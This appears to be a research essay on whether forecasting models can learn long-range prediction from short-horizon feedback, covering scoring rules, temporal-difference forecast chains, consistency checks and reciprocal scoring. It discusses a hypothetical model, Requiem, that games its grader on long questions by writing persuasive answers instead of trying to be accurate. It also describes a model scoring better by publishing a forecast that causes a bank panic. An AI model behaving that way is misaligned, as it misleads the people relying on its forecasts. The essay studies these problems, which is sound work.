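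A logarithmic score, like the reward in *Future-as-Label*, would help. Karger and colleagues recommend it because it is more sensitive to differences between very low probabilities. With log scores, the penalty for using the wrong rate is about 65 times larger at ten years than at 30 days, instead of 2,500 times larger. Karger and colleagues also suggest giving people practice at judging probabilities below 1%.

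No scoring rule can make up for a shortage of events, however. The forecasters need roughly 2,000 independent 30-day questions to tell a 1% default rate from a 0.5% rate. They would expect about 20 defaults at the higher rate and about 10 at the lower. If they agree to accept the higher rate after 16 or more defaults, they will accept it about 84% of the time when it is true and about 5% of the time when the lower rate is true. With 200 questions, they would expect two defaults at the higher rate and one at the lower, and could learn very little.

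Collecting 2,000 monthly questions would take 167 years with one country, but could take 20 months with 100 similar countries. But countries' defaults are not independent, because a global crisis can cause several at once. Even a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same month would roughly double the number of questions needed. OpenForecaster's 52,183 training questions would cover only 26 kinds of rare event at 2,000 questions each.

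If the rate is constant, frequent short questions are the quicker way to learn it. About 30 ten-year questions would separate the two rates equally well, but they would use 3,600 months of history, compared with 2,000 months for the short questions.

The short questions can't confirm that the rate will stay constant. Suppose the default rate has been 1% a month for two years. The chance of a default over the full ten years is 70% if the rate stays at 1%, 51% if it halves after the second year, and 89% if it doubles then.

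Pooling many countries also assumes that they all have the same risk. If half of the 100 countries had a 2% risk each month and the other half had none, about 17 would have defaulted after 20 months, compared with 18 if they all had a 1% risk. Nobody could reliably tell these two results apart. After ten years, the totals would be about 46 and 70.

### Kind and wicked environments

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) examines when experience teaches people the right lesson. It retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid early. The doctor felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid and was always right, because the examination spread the disease from patient to patient.

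Hogarth had earlier called environments like this "wicked", meaning that feedback is misleading, poor or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. The 2015 paper sharpens the distinction by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For instance, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed.

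Someone who practises only on monthly questions has a similar problem, because they never see how much can change in a decade. Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples might not help when the mismatch is systematic. In the default example, 2,000 questions are enough to overcome random error, but even 200,000 questions from the same two years would not show that the rate was about to double.

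Hogarth and colleagues add that people tend to assume the two settings match, so a good monthly record could make a forecaster too confident about decades. But a changing environment can be kind if people can learn from experience how it changes, as they do with the seasons. If the default rate rose steadily through five years of monthly questions, a forecaster could learn both the rate and its trend, but not when the trend would end.

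### When to trust experience

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough chance to learn them. Experienced nurses can sometimes sense that a newborn has a serious infection before the blood tests show it, because both conditions hold. Stock traders lack such cues, since any reliable public cue would already have changed the price.

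Professionals can meet the conditions for one part of their work but not for another. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. They say that finance professionals and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at the short-term tasks then makes them overconfident about their long-term judgments.

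They go further and call long-term political forecasting a "zero-validity" environment, in which nothing useful predicts the outcome. They cite the finding that Tetlock's experts did no better than well-informed amateurs. But both groups did better than chance, so some useful cues must have existed. The later results on nuclear weapons are more direct evidence against the claim, since the specialists beat the generalists on 25-year forecasts despite having almost no feedback on them. This suggests that careful study, unlike quick intuition, can sometimes make up for missing feedback.

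### Do the same conditions apply to a language model?

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their first condition applies to any forecaster. If nothing observable today predicts an outcome in 2036, training can't help a model predict it.

Where cues exist, models may learn them better than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing experts' judgments with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in only eight. Formulas do well when cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect cues that people miss and a formula applies them consistently. A model trained on tens of thousands of questions might learn weak cues too. However, Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and many ten-year questions have neither.

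A model trained on many subjects also sees different places at different stages of the same slow change. Japan's population began to age before South Korea's, so monthly questions about Japanese hospitals or pension funds could teach a model something about South Korea in 2036, although the two countries may differ in ways that affect the forecast. This kind of feedback helps only with changes that have already happened somewhere, not with those that are new everywhere.

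The best argument for transfer in language models is that their training data already includes a great deal of history. They may have learned how empires declined, how long railways took to spread and how often debt crises follow lending booms. Feedback on fast-resolving questions would then only need to train them to turn that information into sensible probabilities. Trained models are better calibrated on exam questions, which is weak evidence that this can happen.

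A 30-day reward does little to reinforce a model's use of its knowledge of slow causes, and training could even teach the model to pursue only rewards that arrive soon. The stock-price study, in which the general-purpose GLM-5.3 did better over several months, is consistent with this concern but doesn't confirm it.

### Distance in time and length of reasoning

AI researchers often use "long-horizon" to mean that a task takes many steps, which is separate from how far ahead a forecast looks. Success at such tasks therefore doesn't by itself show skill at forecasting distant events. Predicting next week's vote in a parliament of ten parties may take dozens of steps, while calculating an event's ten-year risk takes one line of arithmetic if its monthly risk is known to be 1%.

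Training on short tasks can help with longer ones if developers join the short tasks together. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked primary-school maths problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's pay is used to set the price of a wallet, and the final answer is the number of pages someone writes in a year. They trained a small language model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding it only for the final answer. They also tested it on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition for school students.

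| Training | Single problems | Chains of two | Chains of five | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Single problems only | 83.2% | 39.4% | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| Chains of up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Training on chains doubled the model's score on the competition, although the training problems were far easier than the competition's. Training on single problems improved its performance on long chains only a little. If the untrained model's errors had been independent, it should have solved about 69% of the chains of two (0.828²), but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of earlier answers, which single problems don't teach.

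*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a similar gap for tasks made up of several actions. A small model that had learned four-step tasks perfectly completed only five of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks. The same type of model trained directly on sixteen-step tasks completed 17 of 20. So skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to longer ones, even when the only added difficulty is more steps.

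The maths problems included every fact the model needed and the exact rule for getting from one answer to the next, but forecasting questions don't. A model asked about debt defaults in 2036 may not have the current default rate, let alone information about how it will change. Longer reasoning could help by preventing it from losing track of a complicated scenario or failing to compound a risk. But if its evidence fits both a 1% and a 0.5% monthly risk, longer reasoning won't show which is right.

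### Which long questions stand to gain?

Short-range practice should help most with distant questions about common events whose rates change little. Whether a particular country will default on its debt by 2036 is a fairly good example. Many countries have defaulted before, so a forecaster can check a monthly rate against a large group. Practice could also help when a slowly changing cause is already easy to measure. People who will be over 75 in 2036 are already alive, so a forecaster who uses population data sensibly and avoids overconfidence should do well. In both cases, the forecaster must still learn to adjust for the length of the period, and can't learn this from questions that all last a month.

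There is much less reason to expect short-range practice to help with forecasting fast-growing technologies, where small errors about growth multiply and the growth may stop suddenly, as it did in the simulated epidemics. The same goes for political changes that build up over decades without affecting this month's news. Practice may help least with unprecedented events. There will never be 2,000 similar cases to show whether superforecasters or experts are closer to the true chance of human extinction by 2100.

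## Can a distant question be trained through a chain of near ones?

Developers wouldn't have to rely on transfer if they could reward a model's long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's April 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes doing this by splitting one distant question into a series of near ones. The post reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test of the idea since.

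Arun starts with an imaginary model called Requiem. In August 2032, its forecasts one or two weeks ahead are extremely well calibrated, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best superforecasters. Its reasoning about the presidential election three months away is more polished than usual, but events soon depart from what it suggested.

The fault lies in how developers trained Requiem. They always rewarded it soon after it answered. If a question resolved within about a month, the reward depended on the outcome. If it took longer, another model graded the answer immediately, based on how good it looked. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately on the shorter questions, but on the longer ones it learned to write answers that would persuade the grader.

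This is a failure to try. A model that lacks the ability to work out who will win needs better evidence or more practice, but one that has the ability and has never been rewarded for using it only needs that reward.

In Arun's example, one sign that Requiem isn't trying is that it makes mistakes about the next few weeks, which it normally forecasts well. If its election forecast relies on unemployment falling by September, but it predicts a rise when asked about September directly, it is failing to use its own short-term forecast. If the two answers agree and the election forecast is still wrong, the error is more likely due to a lack of ability or bad luck.

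Arun gives no example of a real model with this fault, but it is plausible because developers often train general-purpose models on ratings of how good their answers look. Karger and colleagues suspected something similar of people in the existential-risk tournament, who had little reason to worry about a bad score decades away.

### An election in three links

Arun's remedy is to have the model forecast its own next forecast.

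| Date | What the model forecasts | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its own 7 September forecast | The forecast it gives on 7 September |
| 7 September | Its own 7 October forecast | The forecast it gives on 7 October |
| 7 October | The election result | The result on 7 November |

Every reward arrives within about a month, but only the last depends on what happened.

The forecasts have to be probabilities, not just picks of the likelier outcome. A reader of *Iterative Prediction Markets*, which earlier proposed a chain of yearly betting markets, showed why with a bet on rolling a six in 2030. If traders in each market bet only on whether the next market's price will be above 50%, the prices all end up at about 0%, although the chance of a six is one in six.

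With probabilities, the best answer in the chain is the same as the honest answer to the direct question. Suppose that the September polls are equally likely to be good or bad for a candidate, and that the model's September forecast will be 80% after good polls and 40% after bad ones. The penalty is the squared difference between the August and September forecasts. An August forecast of 60% gives an average penalty of 0.04, while 70% gives 0.05 and 80% gives 0.08. The penalty is lowest when the August forecast is the average of the possible September forecasts. If those are right, 60% is also the candidate's true chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to every link in a chain of any length.

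A martingale is a sequence in which each forecast equals the expected value of the next. Nobody can tell in advance which way the forecast in a martingale will move. If the model could predict in August that its forecast would rise by September, it should have raised the forecast already.

The proposal closely resembles temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988. Sutton's example is a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday, and who learns from each change in the prediction without waiting for Saturday. The standard rule is:

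V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

| Symbol | Meaning | In the election example |
|---|---|---|
| s | The present situation | The polls and other news on 7 August |
| s' | The next situation | The polls and other news on 7 September |
| V(s), V(s') | The forecasts in those situations | 60% and, after good polls, 80% |
| r | Any result that arrives between the two | 0, since nobody has voted yet |
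| γ | How much later results count | 1, meaning they count in full |
| α | How far to move towards the target | Say 0.1, a tenth of the way |

The rule moves the August forecast from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.80 − 0.60) = 0.62. At the last link, V(s') is zero because nothing remains to forecast, and r is 1 if the candidate won and 0 otherwise.

Learning from the next prediction gives steadier feedback than learning from the final outcome, because less can happen in between, but it passes on any error in that prediction. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024) uses this method to predict patients' deaths and describes the trade-off.

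Temporal-difference learning normally teaches a skill. Arun mainly wants to give a model a reason to use a skill it already has, and hopes that explaining the rewards to the model will work fairly well even before any training.

### Ten links to 2036

Suppose the question is whether a country will leave a currency union by December 2036. The model makes a forecast every December from 2026 to 2035. Each forecast is trained toward the next year's forecast, and the 2035 forecast is trained toward the outcome. The true chance is 40%, and for simplicity no news changes it.

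Now suppose the model always adds two points to what it expects. In 2035 it will say 42%, so in 2034 it says 44%, and so on back to 2026, when it says 60%, which is 20 points too high. Each link looks excellent because the forecast misses its target by only two points, a squared error of 0.0004. But the 2026 forecast's squared error against the truth is 0.04, or 100 times as much.

Some errors don't accumulate along the chain. According to Arun, a model that has too little information about currency unions makes the resulting error only once, however long the chain is. The error grows when the model predicts that each later forecast will lean in the same direction.

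How fast the error grows also depends on the scoring rule. Arun considers a model that balances its expected reward against a preference for high probabilities. The error grows linearly along the chain under the Brier score and exponentially under a logarithmic score. For rare events, though, the logarithmic score distorts forecasts less. If the preference adds two percentage points per link to forecasts near 50%, a true probability of 1% becomes 21% after ten links under the Brier score, but only about 2.3% under the logarithmic score.

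Training can correct the bias because each link produces an error that developers can measure. If forecasts typically move by ten points a year for good reasons, a steady two-point gap reaches twice its standard error after about 100 independent comparisons. The last link takes longer to correct because each outcome is either 0% or 100%, so detecting the same gap takes about 2,400 outcomes.

Shorter steps bring quicker rewards but require more links, each of which can add bias. A model like Requiem, which is reliable for about a month, would need 120 monthly links to reach ten years. To keep the total error below 20 points, the bias at each link would have to stay below a sixth of a point.

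### How facts reach the early links

Consecutive forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a model says 90% every December about an event with a 10% chance, the first nine links earn perfect scores because each forecast matches the next. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that a sequence of forecasts of one event is calibrated if and only if each forecast equals the expected value of the next, given all the forecasts so far, and the last forecast is calibrated against the outcome. Developers who start a ten-year chain in December 2026 can begin checking the first condition a year later but can't check the second until 2036. Until then, training might only make the early forecasts agree with later ones that are wrong.

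Other questions can provide real outcomes sooner. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) describes a similar chain for predicting how long something will last. The chance of lasting ten years from today equals the average chance of lasting nine years from next year's situation. The nine-year chance depends on the eight-year chance in the same way, and so on down to one year, where real outcomes are available.

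For example, suppose a year of data on many countries shows how often calm and financially strained countries default on their debts or move from one condition to the other.

| Condition today | Defaults within a year | Calm next year | Strained next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Strained | 10% | 20% | 70% |

A calm country's chance of defaulting within two years is 1% + (90% × 1%) + (9% × 10%) = 2.8%. Extending the calculation to ten years gives about 23%. Compounding the 1% alone gives less than 10%, because it ignores the chance that a calm country becomes strained. So one year of feedback can teach a model something about slow change, if the model learns how situations develop as well as whether the event happens.

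This shortcut assumes that countries will behave in 2035 as they do now, and that "calm" and "strained" capture everything that matters. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) illustrates the second assumption with online shopping. If customers who reach the checkout are equally likely to buy regardless of which version of the website they saw, a learner can pool data from every version. If it treats the checkout as a different situation for each version, it can't pool the data, and temporal difference learning loses its advantage. A language model that reads each country's full history leaves out less, but it is closer to the second case because no two histories are the same.

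The survival method can also train on a weighted mix of both targets, the next forecast and the eventual outcome. Developers could shift the weight towards outcomes as more long-range questions resolve.

### Is next year's forecast a good target?

Later forecasts are useful targets only if the forecaster uses the extra news well, and language models don't always do so. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares how the same models revised their forecasts when given only the latest news on a question and when given the whole sequence of updates. The whole sequence brought no consistent improvement, and it often made the larger models less likely to revise in the same direction as the reference forecasters. These models were small by current standards, at about seven or eight billion parameters.

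A model's starting belief shouldn't predict how that belief will change as the model reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Martingale Score*. In all 18 of their step-by-step reasoning tests on forecasting questions, higher starting probabilities went with larger upward changes, and 15 of the results were statistically significant. On average, a starting forecast 10 points higher came with a change 0.37 points higher at each reasoning step. At that rate, two forecasts that began 10 points apart would be about 14 points apart after ten steps.

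Models with more predictable changes also tended to have worse Brier scores. But He and colleagues tested models that are now old, and measured changes within a single answer rather than between forecasts made a year apart. Their result is a reason to check whether a chain's forecasts drift, but it doesn't show that they would.

Longer chains raise another difficulty, because developers will probably replace the model several times in ten years. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that the martingale rule holds for one person who keeps all their information, but generally fails for the average of people who know different things. Suppose a public estimate says that a city will have 2 million people in 2036, while forecasters' private evidence averages 3 million and is equally reliable. Their average forecast is 2.5 million. If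 each of them instead forecasts that average, their answers average 2.25 million, because everyone has seen the public estimate but not each other's evidence. After ten rounds the average is 2.001 million, and the private evidence has almost no effect. A chain of AI models could lose information in the same way if each had evidence that the next one lacked.

The closest tests with people come from laboratory markets. In *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors* (Hirota and Sunder, 2002), some participants held an asset until it had paid all its dividends, and prices settled at the level the dividends justified. Others left earlier and received the market price, much as a forecaster in the chain gets a reward based on the next forecast. In that case prices stopped tracking the dividends, and participants tended to reason forwards instead of backwards from the final payment. *Investment Horizons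 and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2015) found that price errors grew as the asset passed through more hands. The comparison is loose because traders want profit, not accuracy, but these results suggest that people often fail at the backward reasoning the chain depends on, though a model might do better.

### When could developers trust the chain?

Someone has to measure the final outcome reliably. Arun warns that a model will forecast whatever the developers measure, even if that differs from what they want to know. If a future government might pressure the statistics office, the model has to forecast the published figure rather than the true one.

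The chain also needs someone to score the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* proposed a similar chain of five-year betting markets in 2021, on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. The post suggested that doubts about whether the last market would open might discourage trading but need not distort prices. That seems too optimistic, because only the last market would be settled by the actual outcome.

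A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Arun's examples include a public election forecast that affects how people vote, and a forecast that AI companies will speed up their releases, which leads each company to release faster to avoid falling behind.

The reward can favour the more harmful forecast. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if a model publishes a forecast of 20%, but a forecast of 95% would cause a panic and make failure 95% likely. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the model gets a better score by causing the panic.

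Any kind of forecasting can have this problem, as Arun says, but chains may be more exposed because a published forecast can easily influence the next one. In a price-forecasting experiment by Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021), *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, participants with short horizons settled on self-fulfilling trend predictions, sometimes with large bubbles and crashes. Such bubbles did not appear at longer horizons. Developers could keep the forecasts secret until the event, but then nobody could use them to make decisions.

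Finally, the model has to believe that developers will score it as they promised. If it thinks the question is a test that won't count, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models, and thinks that rewarding only some of the forecasts might work almost as well as rewarding all of them.

### Objections and a possible experiment

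One reader of Arun's post asked why developers don't train on events between a model's knowledge cutoff and the present. To get several years of such events, they could use a model trained on an old text collection ending in about 2022. Another reader noted that Thinking Machines had done roughly this with yes-or-no questions, but was unsure what it showed about models that pursue only quick rewards.

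The suggestion is good for horizons of up to about four years. The outcomes are already known, so even a model that pursues only quick rewards would have a reason to try. It can't reach ten years directly, but it could shorten the chain, since three links of up to four years each would cover a ten-year question. Developers would still have to prevent leaks between questions because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a model trained on who won an election may also have learned who won the primaries.

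Readers of *Higher-order forecasts*, an essay on forecasts about other forecasts, raised two objections to chains of betting markets. The first is that traders in an ordinary market can already profit from next year's price by selling then. If too few people trade for that to work, a chain won't help either, because nobody has a strong reason to expect the next market to be accurate. A model doesn't need trading partners, but it does need a reason to expect the next forecast to be accurate. The second is that markets about markets are easier to manipulate than markets about facts. One reader suggested keeping a single question and paying forecasters over time if later forecasts agree with theirs, but this would have much the same effect as a chain.

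Researchers could test a short chain with existing data. AlphaBet already forecasts each event on several dates. Its developers could train a second copy by scoring each forecast against the next one, and only the last forecast against the outcome, then compare the two copies on new events.

Testing Arun's main claim would require a model that forecasts well at short range but doesn't aim for accuracy at longer range. Researchers could make one by rewarding it for accuracy on one-week forecasts but for polished writing on two-month forecasts. They could then test whether the chain makes its two-month forecasts as accurate as those of a copy rewarded for accuracy at both ranges.

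## Can a distant forecast be graded before its outcome is known?

In a chain of forecasts, developers still can't reward one forecast until the next one is made. Other methods compare a distant forecast with information available before the outcome, such as the forecaster's answers to related questions, other people's forecasts, or earlier events. Developers could also grade forecasts about past decades, if they had a model whose training data contained nothing about them.

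### Checking forecasts against each other

If a forecaster gives a country a 60% chance of leaving a currency union by 2036 and a 60% chance of staying in, we can tell before 2036 that at least one answer is wrong. A consistency check tests whether a forecaster's answers to related questions, asked separately, obey the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

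| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of A and of not-A add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in different words gets the same answer |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than either alone, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either alone, and no likelier than their sum |
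| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" |
| Conditional | A times "B if A happens" equals "A and B" |
| Chained conditional | The same, with three events |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A if B happens" and "A if B doesn't", weighted by the chance of each |

Paleka and colleagues put violations of different rules on one scale by calculating how much a bettor could win from the forecaster without risk. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an American presidential election. If bets are priced at those probabilities, a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 on the winner and keeps 20 cents.

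The actual measure gives smaller profits, because it assumes a market in which prices move as people trade. A bettor who moves a price from f to p gains ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. Moving both parties from 60% to 50% loses 18 cents on the winner and gains 22 cents on the loser, for a certain profit of 4 cents. For an event with forecast f and its opposite with forecast g, the largest certain profit is

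V = −2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

This is zero when the two forecasts add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 1 cent, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give nearly 6 cents, because the same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%. That suits rare events, where an error of a few points can be large. A second measure, which they call frequentist, counts how many standard deviations a set of answers lies from what a coherent forecaster with some random noise would give.

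Both measures can be calculated without knowing the outcome, so they work at any horizon. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028, including one on whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and built 3,000 checks from them. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones, but only 7% of the consequence checks.

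Chandak and colleagues ran the same checks on OpenForecaster, the model they trained on questions from the news. The main text of their paper reports that training made its long-term predictions 44% more consistent on the arbitrage measure and 19% more consistent on the frequentist one. The appendix reports overall improvements of only 15% and 4%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The smaller figures are safer to use because they match the scores printed beside them (from 0.031 to 0.026, and from 0.172 to 0.165).

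Results also varied widely around the average. On the arbitrage measure, violations of the "and" rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule, the simplest of the ten, rose by 46%. Training on news events seems to have changed how the model forecasts events a few years away, mostly for the better, but this doesn't show whether the new forecasts are more accurate.

### Coherent and wrong

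In the earlier example, countries have a steady 1% monthly chance of default, or 70% over ten years. One forecaster believes the monthly chance is 0.1% and correctly calculates from it a 6% chance of default within five years, 11% within ten and 89% for no default within ten. These forecasts would pass every check. A second forecaster gives 75% for default within ten years and 35% for no default, which fails the negation check because the two add up to 110%. But the 75% is five points from the true 70%, while the first forecaster's 11% is 59 points away. On the ten-year default question, the first forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.55, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, and the second's is about 0.21.

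A forecaster can pass most of the consistency checks without considering the questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. It also satisfies four other rules, and fails only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules.

Models that broke fewer rules tended to forecast better. Total arbitrage violations had a correlation of 0.62 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.49 on questions from news articles. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, did only slightly worse, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The frequentist totals had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66, and the conditional rule alone reached 0.92 and 0.71 on the arbitrage measure. However, the best result is probably partly luck, because it was one of many from ten rules and two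 measures, tested on a small group of models. All of these questions resolved between May and August 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest that the relationship may hold at longer horizons, but they could not test this. Anyone who has stored models' answers to the 2028 questions will be able to test it once those questions resolve.

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't mean that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this by replacing a model's forecasts with the nearest coherent ones. The model became more consistent on the rules they corrected, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. They warn that a model trained on consistency alone could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

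Later work has had more success by using real outcomes as well. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read another model's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions, then revise the forecasts together. The training rewarded both consistency and accuracy on resolved questions. On ForecastBench, the revisions reduced the size of consistency violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

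| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of the consequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model as reviser | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained reviser removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. When the trained reviser couldn't read the original reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, so most of its benefit seems to come from spotting which of two conflicting forecasts has the better argument. That could help with long-range forecasts too, but the test didn't include any, since its questions came out between May and July 2026 and had resolved by November.

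### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. A forecast about pandemics in 2050 can therefore be scored within days.

If you expect other forecasters to study a question carefully and report what they find, your best way to predict their answers is to do the same. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate how this can fail with an example in which three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once everyone expects a particular answer, nobody gains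 by switching to another, because a mismatch loses the prize. But if everybody knows that one of them always does the serious work, the others have to do it too in order to win.

That solution assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, which is plausible for next week's oil price but not for human extinction by 2100.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, each person gave a best guess and a range for ten quantities on 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and share prices. Karger and colleagues randomly chose who could win a prize for accuracy, who could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and who entered a prize draw regardless of their answers. The table shows median errors, in standard deviations from the prize-draw group's average, so more negative is better.

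| Group | Best guess | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' answers worked as well as rewarding them for predicting reality, and for ranges it worked slightly less well. Both rewards clearly worked better than the prize draw. But the horizon was under a month, and the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on what happened, so the reciprocal group was indirectly predicting reality. On a question about 2050, neither group would have such a prize, so only their own wish to be right would give them a reason to forecast accurately.

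A second study used the method on questions that nobody can resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams with strong forecasting records predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Later research on similar policies supported some of the ranking, including the weak effect of contact tracing, but gave less support to the forecasters' top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

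The same people also forecast deaths with no sudden change of policy, and those forecasts can be checked. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September. So they did worse at the longer horizon, and nothing in the close agreement about policies indicated that they would.

### How the reward can punish the right answer

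If both groups share a mistake, reciprocal scoring pays people to repeat it. For example, if both groups put a risk at 5%, a member with strong evidence that it is 20% would get a perfect score for reporting 5% and lose money for reporting 20%, which is 15 points from the other group's median. A Brier score based on the outcome would favour the honest 20%, with an average of 0.160 against 0.183 for 5% (lower is better).

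Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to deal with this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the most valuable evidence may be harder to find. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team will miss it about 61% of the time. Even if one person finds it, the median may not move much. Chains of forecasts can lose private information in much the same way.

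Superforecasters and experts made a shared error in the 2022 existential-risk tournament when asked whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but AI systems did reach gold level. A superforecaster who said 50% would have been 41 points from the experts' figure, compared with only six for one who said 2.3%, yet would have earned the better Brier score, 0.25 rather than 0.95.

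The tournament paid bonuses to people who predicted other participants' forecasts well and wrote persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether these abilities are early signs of reliable long-range forecasting. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

That could mean that people with better judgment see less risk. It could also be that people tend to assume others agree with them, which makes their guesses about others more accurate when their own views are typical than when they are extreme. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, which fits this second explanation. Understanding other people's opinions is a real skill, but someone's forecast for 2100 could be right or wrong whether or not they have it.

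In their 2022 proposal for forecasting existential risks, Karger and colleagues warn that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, and trusting reciprocal scores only where these have been shown to reduce noise or bias or to predict real events. Nobody yet knows whether reciprocal forecasts lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, but they expect so, because people will be more careful if they know they will be scored soon.

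### Events along the way

Some near events should change a forecast of a distant one. If AI is going to disrupt office work by 2040, signs of it should appear well before then, and forecasters can say in advance what those signs would be. Karger and colleagues want indicators that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to each other, since two indicators that always move together provide little more information than one.

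A conditional tree shows how a nearer event would change a distant forecast. Forecasters start with an event that will resolve fairly soon, then forecast later events separately for each way it could turn out. In an example with made-up figures, the first event is AI scoring above 70% on a software-engineering test by 2030. If that happens, forecasters give a 45% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year by 2045. If it doesn't, they give 10%. Further branches lead to the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. A tree that started with whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series in 2030 would be a poor one, because the growth forecast would be 15% either way.

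Karger and colleagues measure the difference between good and bad questions with what they call the evidence ratio:

Evidence ratio = |average forecast if A happens − average forecast if A doesn't| ÷ (average spread of forecasts within the two branches + ε)

The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If forecasts of rapid growth have a spread of 10 points in the first branch and 6 in the second, the software test has a ratio of about 35/8, or 4.4, while the Red Sox question has a ratio of about zero.

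The ratio leaves out how likely the near event is. Karger and colleagues note that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction, but is too unlikely to make a useful indicator. A small naval clash in the South China Sea is much likelier but would change that risk little. The best indicators lie between these extremes.

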